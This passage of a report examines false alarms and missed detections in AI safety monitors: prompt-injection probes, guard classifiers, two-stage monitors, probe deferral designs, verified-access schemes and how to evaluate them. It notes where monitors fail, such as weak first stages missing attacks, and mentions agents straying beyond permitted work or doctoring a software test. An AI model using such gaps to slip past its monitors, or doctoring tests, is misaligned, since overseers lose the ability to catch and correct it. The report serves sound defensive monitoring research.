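| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply with almost no loss in detection, even on harmless instructions, which were not in the training data. Part of the improvement came from a different way of fitting the probe, but with that change alone the probe still flagged 59% of the moments without an injection. In new applications the probe's scores were lower overall, so it also missed many more plain-text attacks. This is direct evidence about agents, though they worked in four simulated applications.

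Adding one kind of example mostly reduced false alarms on that same kind. Adding only the injection-free moments reduced false alarms on those moments from 57% to 22%, but on the formatted notices only from 96% to 89%. Adding only the notices reduced false alarms on notices to 12% and on injection-free moments to 37%. Mishra and colleagues' probes had a similar limitation, since training them on alarming words did not fix their false alarms on jailbreak-style prompts.

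The effect of adding harmless examples to the training data also depends on where the examples come from. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test of text classifiers that detect prompt injection, added 419 harmless prompts containing security language to the training data. The best classifier's false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts written in the same style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. A second classifier's rate on the public prompts fell from 46% to 39%. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference.

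Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem either. Before the extra training, about a third of the harmless test prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1 in one run of the best classifier. At any threshold that kept its F1 score at 0.95 or higher, its average false alarm rate on the public prompts was at least 22.6%. Shire and Kim did not try training on examples from the public collections. A company's equivalent would be transcripts from its own security and biology teams that reviewers have cleared. These are probably a better source of hard negatives than prompts a model has written to look suspicious.

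Some guard models now use matched pairs throughout. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on about 1.26 million prompts in 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, its developers generated harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average false alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% on seven public tests, and its average F1 score beat those of open guards up to 30 times its size. Those guards differ from it in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pairs contributed. A 4.3% false alarm rate would also still produce more alerts than a review team could handle.

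### A second, stronger monitor

In a two-stage system, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can then afford more false alarms, because a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. The system filters conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is indirect evidence about monitors of agents. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions:

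| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads answers together with questions | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The second stage mainly saved money. Refusals fell by almost half when one classifier began to read each answer in the context of its question, and adding the second stage changed the rate little. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it, at a small fraction of the cost. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction in refusals for the final system, but this is relative to the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%, and the newer version of that design in the table had already reached 0.073%. All these rates also depend on the thresholds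 the researchers chose.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage and the system refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Topic may still affect which conversations the system refuses. In a separate test, a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, and the probe's score has a weight of 55% in the final system's second-stage decision. The refusal rate for biologists could be many times the overall rate.

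Topic detection can still be useful as the first stage of a monitor. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology filter starts with a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is about biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then checks the content that the first one selects. The first stage doesn't harm biologists as long as the second classifies the request itself.

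A weak first stage can lose cases that the second stage would have caught. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on web requests, some of which contained types of attack the system had not trained on. One language model alone caught 99% of attacks that try to reach files outside a website's folder. With a simple text classifier in front that forwarded only the top 20% of traffic, the pair caught 19%. A better first stage raised this to 79%, and hand-written rules raised it to 97%. The rules did badly on attacks that bypass a login, most of which they did not distinguish from ordinary traffic.

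Kramár and colleagues tried a different design for Gemini, in which a probe decides the clear cases and defers those near its threshold to a language model. Deferring more cases reduced errors up to a point and then increased them, though most of the differences were within the margin of uncertainty. This design may work poorly against topic-driven false alarms. If the probe is confidently wrong about a harmless transcript about malware, as the classifiers in *PIDS-Bench* often were about security prompts, the transcript never reaches the better model.

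### The assigned task and proof of authorisation

Some false alarms will remain until the monitor has information from outside the transcript. The easiest information to add is the assigned task, and Anthropic's coding-agent monitor blocked legitimate actions when it wasn't given the task. The monitor should get the task from the system that assigned it, since an agent's account of its instructions may be wrong.

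Verified-access schemes provide evidence about who is making a request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI then began extending it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and released a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled programs for malware. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer classifier-based refusals with GPT-5.5, but that it still restricts requests that could enable real harm.

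In the worked example, if verified users had one twentieth of the usual odds of misbehaving, the best threshold for their work would be higher by ln(20) / 2, or about 1.5. That equals the sensitive topic's effect on the score, so the monitor's bias would do no harm for these users. A verification scheme that admitted many impostors would justify a much smaller increase.

Published evaluations of these schemes are hard to find, especially for biology, where Anthropic also plans to use verified access. A useful evaluation would compare the share of legitimate requests blocked before and after approval, and count misuse by approved users. It would also count rejected and abandoned applications, since independent researchers and small laboratories may find it harder than large companies to prove their credentials.

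Verification helps less when a monitor oversees untrusted agents. An employee's credentials show that the company allowed the malware analysis, but they are no evidence that the agent did nothing else. To check whether the agent stayed within the permitted work, the monitor needs a description of its scope, as in Anthropic's advice to outside testers.

### What a sound evaluation reports

A developer who has tried any of these remedies should be able to publish, for each topic:

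- the false alarm rate and detection rate at the threshold in use, with the number of cases behind each;
- the same two rates on matched pairs, including any cases the monitor refused to score;
- where the harmless examples came from, and whether the monitor trained on similar ones;
- both rates after each stage, if there is more than one;
- the date of the last calibration and any change since then to the monitor or to the model whose internal state it reads.

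The evaluation needs ordinary traffic as well as matched pairs, because the pairs are harder than most real work and usually few in number. A monitor that flagged none of the 70 harmless cases in a set of matched pairs could still have a false alarm rate of about 4%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require 300 harmless cases without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000. Only real work supplies enough harmless transcripts to measure false alarm rates as low as the alert rates that companies report.

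Measuring detection takes fewer transcripts than measuring false alarms, but they are harder to get. About 60 harmful transcripts per topic would be enough to measure a detection rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points. Most would have to be staged. They should include misbehaviour in plain language, such as the doctored software test, because otherwise the evaluation will cover only the harm that is easiest for monitors to detect.
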